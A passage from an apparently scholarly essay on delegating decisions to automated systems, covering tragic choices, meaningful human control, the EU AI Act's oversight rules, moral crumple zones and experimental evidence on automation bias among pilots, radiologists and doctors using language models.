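Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which means hiding from the truth. They can take responsibility for it, which often brings guilt and unfair blame. Or they can get someone else to decide, but this may only move the distress to that person, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material all day. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher argues that we get the full benefit only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result. He restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that too much delegation could weaken our moral agency.

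One objection is that somebody still chose to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it would not be. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field are not responsible for where he draws the boundary. Danaher adds that if the choice was truly tragic, it may have been wrong to blame anyone for it, even without delegation.

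I don't think either reply is enough to justify the gap, because the farmers' arbitrator can give reasons and answer for them, and nobody does that in Danaher's case.

If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, we could stop blaming doctors without having a machine decide. Danaher might answer that habits of guilt and blame are hard to break, and he does suggest that machines could help.

Another objection is that a lottery would spare people the burden just as well. Danaher agrees for evenly balanced cases, but thinks that dividing a health budget involves weighing many considerations that are less balanced. This reply weakens his argument, because the less balanced the considerations are, the more likely it is that one choice is better and that somebody should be held responsible for getting it wrong. Companies could also try to escape blame for a profitable choice by calling it tragic.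 Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice to a machine, and suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

### Unusual cases

A system that is more accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular person. If a formula predicts that a tenant will pay her rent, but the letting agent knows that she lost her job this morning, he should take that into account.

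Defenders of formulas reply that people see exceptions too often. Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The formula gets ten wrong because it lacks a decisive fact, and it gets 80 per cent of the others right. A reviewer corrects all ten, but also overrides 50 ordinary decisions on hunches no better than chance. Those hunches turn about 40 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, so overall she adds about 20 errors. She would have reduced errors only if she had followed fewer than 17 hunches. An employer could therefore allow overrides only for reasons that a colleague can check, such as a lost job.

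This works best when people know what the formula includes. The letting agent can see that a short formula has no entry for this morning's news, but he cannot easily tell what a neural network has learned from its data. A good average record is also weak evidence about cases unlike those in the record. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems become less reliable when a case differs from the data they learned from, and often give no warning. Some image-recognition systems, for instance, rely too much on colour and mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas.

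### One error in many places

When many organisations use the same system, they share its errors. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects one good applicant in five, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If the employers all switch to the same program, which wrongly rejects only one in ten, they make half as many mistakes, but one good applicant in ten now gets no offer from any of them.

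Defenders can reply that human mistakes are not independent either, since ten recruiters may share a prejudice. One program is also easier to correct than thousands of people. Danaher makes a related point about the few companies that control most AI assistants. Their power is a danger, but it also makes it easier to identify whom to hold accountable, and people can sometimes choose a smaller provider.

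But somebody has to discover the error first. ProPublica could report a racial pattern in COMPAS's mistakes because its journalists could compare the scores with what defendants later did. An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done, though it could hire a few of them anyway to find out. Employers could also use different programs, so that one program's error does not shut an applicant out everywhere.

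### Who chooses the goal

Even a perfectly accurate machine has to be given a goal. The model of business students' success gave equal weight to grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of their employer, and promotions and raises. The model outperformed the participants, but that does not show that a business school should select for these things. A school that wanted to admit the people who would benefit most would need a different model.

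The choice is harder when goals conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program marks 50 people in the first group as high risk, 30 of them correctly, and 20 people in the second, 12 of them correctly. The mark is equally reliable in both groups, since 60 per cent of those marked in each will reoffend. But the program wrongly marks 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 per cent. As Danaher notes, researchers have shown that no system can satisfy every such standard of fairness at once.

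Defenders reply that judges face the same conflict and usually settle it without anyone noticing, whereas a program's designers have to make the trade-off explicit. Danaher reports this argument with some sympathy, but thinks an opaque system may sometimes be better in tragic cases because it spares people from confronting what they gave up. A defender can't claim both advantages for the same decision. For sentencing, openness is surely the better choice, because a defendant needs to know which standard the court used in order to object to it.

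If machines decided individual cases, people would exercise their moral judgement mainly in setting the goal, once and in public. This may be an improvement where case-by-case judgement is careless or prejudiced. But people often discover what a rule leaves out only when they have to apply it to someone, so those who set the goal would still need to hear from people who know the cases.

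## The case for automation under meaningful human control

Someone who accepts that dependence on automated systems is dangerous, but also that formulas have a good record, may look for a compromise. Machines would make many of the decisions, but a person would still be able to understand what the system is doing, intervene when it goes wrong and answer for the result.

Human control is easy to arrange on paper. A benefits agency might have a program that searches its records for signs of fraud. When the program flags a claim, the agency stops the claimant's payments only if an officer approves the flag. She is free to reject as many flags as she likes, but she gets 100 an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each, so it is not obvious that she controls anything.

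### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over lethal force, but not on what that control requires. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the term still has no universally accepted definition. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed one that engineers have since built on. They observe that someone can be "in the loop" without being in control. She may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on, or she may control one part of a process but not the parts that matter morally.

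Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man who knows he ought to go outside to help somebody, but can't bring himself to, fails to respond to a reason he recognises. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide, and apply both conditions to the whole process.

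The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition, so we also have to ask what it would have done if the facts had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. If it had been shown a husky in snow, it would have labelled the dog a wolf.

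Suppose the program flags shared bank accounts because many people who cheated the benefits agency in the past had one. The agency wants to stop paying people who aren't entitled to benefits, but the program would flag a woman who shares an account with her disabled mother whether or not she was entitled to them. An officer who has only 36 seconds will see little besides the flag, but one with enough time could find out why they share the account. The officer and the program together would then respond to the right reason.

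The reasons a system tracks don't have to be its operator's own. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, even if its owner interprets them differently, and the fraud program should follow the law on benefits rather than the officer's opinion of claimants. A system can also be under meaningful human control and do great wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The commander is culpable because he is in control. Meaningful human control is therefore not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable, although it is necessary. The two philosophers admit that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system tracks them.

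Tracing, their other condition, concerns who can answer for the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. With machines, we may trace responsibility to other people, such as an engineer or a manager. The condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold her responsible.

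The same person has to meet both parts of this condition. Otherwise, there can be a responsibility gap even when everyone is conscientious. The engineers who built the fraud program may know that shared accounts cause errors but assume that the officer will catch them, while the officer, who knows she will be blamed for a wrong approval, assumes that the program has already checked the claim.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who operate a system should check whether it lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. The officer's best chance to exercise control may therefore come before the first flag arrives, when she can tell her managers that 36 seconds is too short. If they ignore her, they bear more of the responsibility.

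The account also does not require a person to approve every decision. Some writers on weapons hold that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before an attack, even if nobody approves the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance like this, but doubt that existing procedures achieve it, because commanders may not understand the weapon well enough. An agency might have more control over a carefully tested program that runs unattended than over a poor one overseen by an exhausted officer.

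### Four properties for designers

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, derived four properties meant to help.

People should define the situations in which the system ought to operate, and the system should stay within them. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to moral limits, because people can use a tool in ways they ought not to, such as using a hammer as a weapon. The benefits agency might decide that the program should never handle claims from people in hospital, whose records often look odd for innocent reasons.

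People and automated systems also need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. A driver is in danger if they believe the car is in charge when it is designed to leave the driver in charge. In the agency, the designers may have intended a flag to mean that a case is worth checking, while the officer takes it to mean that fraud is likely.

A further property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a manager who has the final say over who gets a job but signs off on a program's recommendations without assessing the candidates. Suppose the officer needs 12 minutes to check a flag properly, because she has to open the file, compare it with wage records and perhaps phone somebody. She can then judge only five of the 100 flags she has authority over each hour.

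The last property is a link between the system's actions and people's decisions. People who make morally important decisions about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and an investigator should later be able to find the decisions that led to a given outcome. If the agency keeps no record of who set the program's threshold and who fixed the rate of 100 an hour, the claimant's file will contain only the officer's name.

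Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all of these properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. They also treat each property as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it is enough. This is a weakness for anyone who has to approve a particular system, because they can easily agree that 36 seconds is too short but will find it much harder to say whether four minutes is enough.

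### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to change the system or its effects. The officer has it if payments continue when she rejects a flag, but not if another department reinstates the flag overnight. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when, and this is what she most obviously lacks. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Some cars monitor whether the driver is watching the road, but people in an office are unlikely to notice that an officer has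 stopped reading.

Fitting intentions means that the officer wants to reduce the risks. She may stop wanting this if her manager judges her by how many flags she clears or how much money she saves. Sterz and colleagues warn that making overseers justify themselves may lead them to take more care, or to avoid overriding the system because they would have to explain why. If the officer must write a paragraph for every flag she rejects and nothing for those she approves, she can keep up only by approving them.

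Sterz and colleagues consider a person morally responsible when the first three of these conditions are met. If they are right, an officer without epistemic access is an ineffective safeguard and is not responsible for the mistakes she fails to catch. The agency can't fairly blame her for a judgement it gave her too little time to make, though she might still be responsible for not telling anyone that she needed more time.

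### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has adopted part of this. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Article calls automation bias.

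These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, which here would be the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 obliges others to enable the officer to be aware of automation bias, but doesn't oblige her to be free of it, and even if she is fully aware of it, she still has only 36 seconds. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Article singles out one bias when tiredness, low motivation and many other biases also matter.

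The measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", and the Article sets no minimum time for a decision. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but Sterz and colleagues expect courts will have to decide what counts as effective. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so no agency or supplier has to comply with Article 14 until then.

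### Whether oversight makes bad systems respectable

The most damaging criticism of rules requiring human oversight is that they may do harm even when everyone obeys them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines the word precisely.

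Ben Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies demand, since they follow algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right. The policies therefore give false comfort, because a government can point to a person checking the results to justify adopting a system it would otherwise have had to reject. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When people objected, the service described it as merely a second opinion.

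Ben Green's best example is a ruling on COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the sentence of a man named Loomis because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no point in using them if they may not change any. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough and whether it had any place in sentencing.

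He would replace this kind of oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. The benefits agency would have to show that officers can spot wrong flags in 36 seconds, which it presumably could not do.

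Sterz and colleagues reply that we shouldn't dismiss human oversight before we have a clear idea of what makes it effective. They consider the evidence mixed, since in some cases operators have caught a system's errors. Designers may also be able to help, for example by having people form their own view before they see the system's output. Defenders can add that they never counted rubber-stamping as meaningful control, and regulators in the EU and Britain have said that it does not count as human involvement.

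Defining effective oversight answers the charge that meaningful human control is an empty idea, but not the charge that people can't exercise that control. Ben Green's proposal looks like an improvement on the middle position rather than an alternative to it, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to rely on human oversight. But the officials and citizens who review an agency's report may also be short of time and inclined to trust experts, so they too could approve it without real scrutiny. They would at least have weeks to consider one system, while the officer has seconds to consider each claimant.

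### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in the process also provides someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the concept named in its title, which Yeung also uses, through an analysis of several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

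Ben Green describes a case in which police in Detroit arrested a man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for investigating badly, and so did the police chief, who said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but they did not make the decision to give the police such an unreliable tool.

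Tracing is meant to prevent this. If an operator could not have understood or controlled the system, through no fault of her own, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility back to the people who designed, supplied or approved it. But those people often have more influence over the inquiry than the operator does. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, notes that so many people contribute to a system that it can be hard to find out who did what, and that some of them have an interest in misrepresenting their part. The principle of tracing won't stop them from doing so. Records of who made which decision would help, but only if the law requires agencies and suppliers to keep them and hand them over.

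Coeckelbergh also considers the people who are owed an explanation. A claimant whose payments have stopped can fairly demand reasons, and "the program flagged you" is not one. If the officer can't say more than that, the agency has kept someone who can be blamed for the result but can't explain it.

### More work than people can review

Even a well-designed system can produce more than people can check. Software companies are an early test of this, because AI has greatly increased the amount of code they produce. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about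 twice as much to do. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew more than the percentages suggest. If the figures cover the same periods, then for every 100 changes at the start, people reviewed 89 and left 11. Later there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes, but the number left unreviewed still grew ninefold. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review, not by having people review faster. In the period after the company introduced its target, changes written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to acceptance, so reviewers had not simply stopped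 paying attention.

Studies of open-source software suggest something similar, but less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the code changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate was only about 50 per cent before such agents came into use, and then fell below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by a person and an AI together are closed without any explicit review. Such changes are approved faster, and with less scrutiny, when they come from people with little ownership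 of the code than when they come from core members.

These studies measure whether anyone reviewed a change, not whether the code got worse. Some of the unreviewed changes were surely trivial, and a company can often repair bad code the next day. If a benefits agency skips its reviews, somebody may lose her home. But both face the same pressure to skip reviews, because automation increases the number of decisions without a matching increase in reviewers.

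Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that people needn't review everything. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting the cases that most need attention. They describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

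Suppose that 10 of the 100 flags the officer receives each hour are wrong. If she properly checks five at random, she will find one wrong flag every two hours on average. If another program picks the five most doubtful and three of these are wrong, she will find three every hour, six times as many. But seven innocent people an hour will still lose their payments without anyone checking their cases, and the selection program needs oversight too. She could use one of her five checks on a flag drawn at random from the rest, so that the agency can estimate how many innocent people the program misses.

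The agency could also change what a flag does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may stay under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. Similarly, a flag might lead only to a letter asking the claimant about the shared account, and payments would continue until an officer had read the reply. Most people flagged by mistake would then have a worried evening instead of losing a month's rent, although some claimants, probably including the most vulnerable, won't answer the letter.

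If payments must stop at once, officers should check every flag properly, and the agency needs 20 officers where it has one. The program may then no longer save any money.

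## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

If the benefits agency hires 20 officers to check every flag, they still have to recognise the wrong ones. Critics of dependence expect the officers to gradually defer to the program. Supporters of delegation worry that the officers will overrule it when it is right. Supporters of meaningful human control have to show that people with enough time and information can tell correct flags from wrong ones.

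Researchers test this by mixing wrong advice with correct advice and watching what people do. A doctor who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have got the case wrong anyway, so to show that the advice did harm, an experiment must also measure how people do without it.

### Pilots and radiologists

In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a simulator an engine fire to deal with. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 per cent did so although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

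Skitka and colleagues looked into why people miss the machine's mistakes. In one study, people who believed that computers make better decisions than humans were much more likely to follow computer advice that contradicted the information in front of them. In a 2000 study, the link was weak. Skitka and colleagues concluded that when information is harder to get, errors depend far more on the attention and effort people put into getting it.

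In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey observed that the bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends an action than when it only helps with the analysis. The bias also tends to be stronger when users get no indication of how confident the system is in each case. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found the bias even among people with a single task, such as interpreting heart traces, so relieving the benefits officer of her other work may not be enough.

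In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45.5 per cent. Some of this gap may have arisen because right suggestions helped the radiologists rather than because wrong ones misled them.

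*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

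### Faulty advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor reasons as well as a diagnosis, which makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained doctors would notice subtle mistakes in such advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

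*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports that doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received faulty ones in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss fell on the three faulty cases, it came to 28 points on each. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among them may have been nearer 40 points per faulty case.

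The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would have missed the help that the other group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes better evidence of harm, from a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice led to significantly lower accuracy than no advice.

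Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4, while others used only conventional resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors who had the model made too little use of it, and would have scored much higher by following it blindly.

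Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that people sometimes accepted an AI program's wrong answers and sometimes rejected its right ones. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The program was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, though they did worse on the photographs where the program was wrong. Copying all its answers would have given them 83.3 per cent.

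Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, but it could not have lowered it much, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. With AI this rose to about 33 per cent, although the program was right in nearly 80 per cent of cases. The doctors did not follow much of the good advice either, which partly explains their resistance to the bad. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, nevertheless describes expertise as a firewall against the machine's errors.

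The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is stronger evidence for the value of expertise, since the students deferred to the program more often than the doctors did. But it does not show how well experienced doctors would resist wrong advice on cases they can normally diagnose.

### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Two people can follow the same wrong advice for different reasons. Suppose a program flags a woman who shares a bank account with her disabled mother, and a note explaining the account is one click away. One officer approves the flag without opening the note. Another reads it and thinks the woman is probably honest, but approves the flag anyway because the program is usually right.

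Jovchevski and colleagues say the first officer shows weak automation bias, which means following a system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. The second officer shows strong automation bias, because she knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. Both kinds require the evidence to be accessible in practice, so an officer with 36 seconds per flag shows neither if opening the note would take longer.

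Jovchevski and colleagues fault the two officers for different reasons. The officer who didn't look was negligent, since her role required her to check and she exposed the claimant to a risk she could have avoided. The officer who read the note did look, but she wrongly treated the program's judgement as more authoritative than her own simply because it came from the program. They argue that this interferes with her autonomy, because she acts against a belief she holds or stops regarding herself as someone entitled to decide. It also breaches her duty to the claimant to use human judgement when the stakes are high. They accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, especially when it is much better than people at a task they can't check.

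This concession makes strong automation bias hard to identify. An officer who doubts her own judgement and knows the program has a good record may be right to follow it, even if it is wrong this time. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure of herself the person is. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. He knows the program learned from data containing few such people, but he defers to its high-risk rating because it has generally been accurate.

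The loan officer is a convincing example of bias because he had a reason to distrust the program in this case. A wrong outcome alone would not show bias, since anyone who follows a good but imperfect machine will sometimes be wrong. The test should be whether following the machine against one's own judgement leads to better decisions over many similar cases.

In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts gave up their own view for the program's. This made the estimate better in 29 cases and worse in 38, so they would have done slightly better by not deferring. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

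In a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, players in a game judged from another player's record how likely he was to cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate with him. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they had no advice, and 44 per cent did when they believed an AI had advised it. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect, so the players seem to have given the advice extra weight because it was labelled as coming from an AI.

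Some people defer to the machine without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk scores were reliable but still preferred to use them, because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Making the evidence easier to see could help the officer who didn't open the note, but it would do little for the one who deferred after reading it, and it wouldn't help with a judge who defers to reduce those risks.

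### When pairs beat the better partner

A single experiment can't show whether people and machines generally work well together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments. It compares the person working with AI against either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. To put different tasks on one scale, it uses Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores.

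On average, a person and an AI working together did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Together they outperformed the person alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The earlier 100-case example suggests why. When a machine is more accurate than the person checking it, the person has many right answers they could wrongly change and few wrong ones to correct. The experiments don't prove this explanation, but they make it unwise to assume that adding a person to a more accurate machine will improve the accuracy of its decisions.

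*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, found much the same with far more data. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But only 171 results included a measure of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but both estimates are so uncertain that it may not have grown.

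Comparing a person and machine working together with the better of the two working alone is a hard test, partly because an employer may not know in advance which is better. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of this variation was not due to chance, so some combinations probably do beat both partners. The average results support delegating decisions to the machine where it is clearly better and accuracy is all that matters, and keeping people in charge of decisions that people make better.

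### Explanations and warnings

Explanations meant to help people check a machine's reasons can also make its mistakes more misleading. Xu and colleagues showed some lay people only a program's answer and its confidence, and showed others an explanation written by a language model as well. When the program was right, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the explanation and by 8.6 points without it. When the program was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 points without it.

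So the explanations mainly made people follow the program more, whether or not it was right. This could still improve results overall. When the program gave ten right answers and two wrong ones, lay people gained 7.7 points with the explanation and 4.8 with the answer alone, though this difference could be due to chance. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, explanations would help on balance whenever the program was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. They would also increase over-reliance, which might harm patients with unusual skin conditions.

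Explanations can work better for specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists whose average accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the AI's answer alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. An explanation helps people catch an error only if they know enough to see what is wrong, and many people rely on a system because they lack that knowledge.

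Warning people that a system makes mistakes can backfire. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, people trusted it more. Perhaps people find an error less alarming when it makes sense to them. The doctors in Pakistan had received 20 hours of training and were still less accurate when the advice was faulty, so a general warning at the bottom of a screen is unlikely to help much.

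### Displaying confidence

A warning is more useful if it marks which answers need checking. Sheikh and Alizai, who worked on the trial in Pakistan, and their colleagues tested this in another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors were also shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

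This is one of the more encouraging results, because the change helped and a hospital could make it cheaply. But the researchers planted the errors themselves, and other models may spot such errors easily. A case difficult enough to mislead ChatGPT may mislead the other models too, and then the light will be green when it should be red. Doctors who have learned to trust the light would have even less reason to check. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that no one can yet reliably estimate how uncertain a language model's answer is.

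### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they rely on the system, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the system's. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order matters by showing some participants the program's suggestion at the start and others only after they had answered. Everyone answered twice, and the order made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

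The order may still have affected how people reached their answers. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the program was right. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when they saw the suggestion first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who received explanations from a language model, the share was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the doctors' firewall, but the measure suits them poorly. Without any advice, a doctor who is right 11.5 per cent of the time would miss two difficult cases in a row about 78 per cent of the time, and would then count as deferential. The abstract of the 2026 version, which Stanford reproduces, says only that seeing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

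People can also change their answer after committing to it. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment had made their own estimates, but still replaced 38 good ones with worse ones. Cognitive forcing should therefore work better against weak automation bias, by making people look at the evidence, than against strong automation bias.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's also takes time and reduces goodwill. Suppose this adds one minute to each of a radiologist's 100 scans a day, and the machine is wrong about one of them. She then spends an extra hour and 40 minutes for one chance to catch an error, which she might have caught anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing a 2021 study of cognitive forcing by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, report that people who are less fond of effortful thought are more prone to over-rely. The people who most need to commit first may therefore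 be the ones who like doing it least. The hospital could ask for a first opinion only on the scans where an error would do the most harm.

### Rare errors at work

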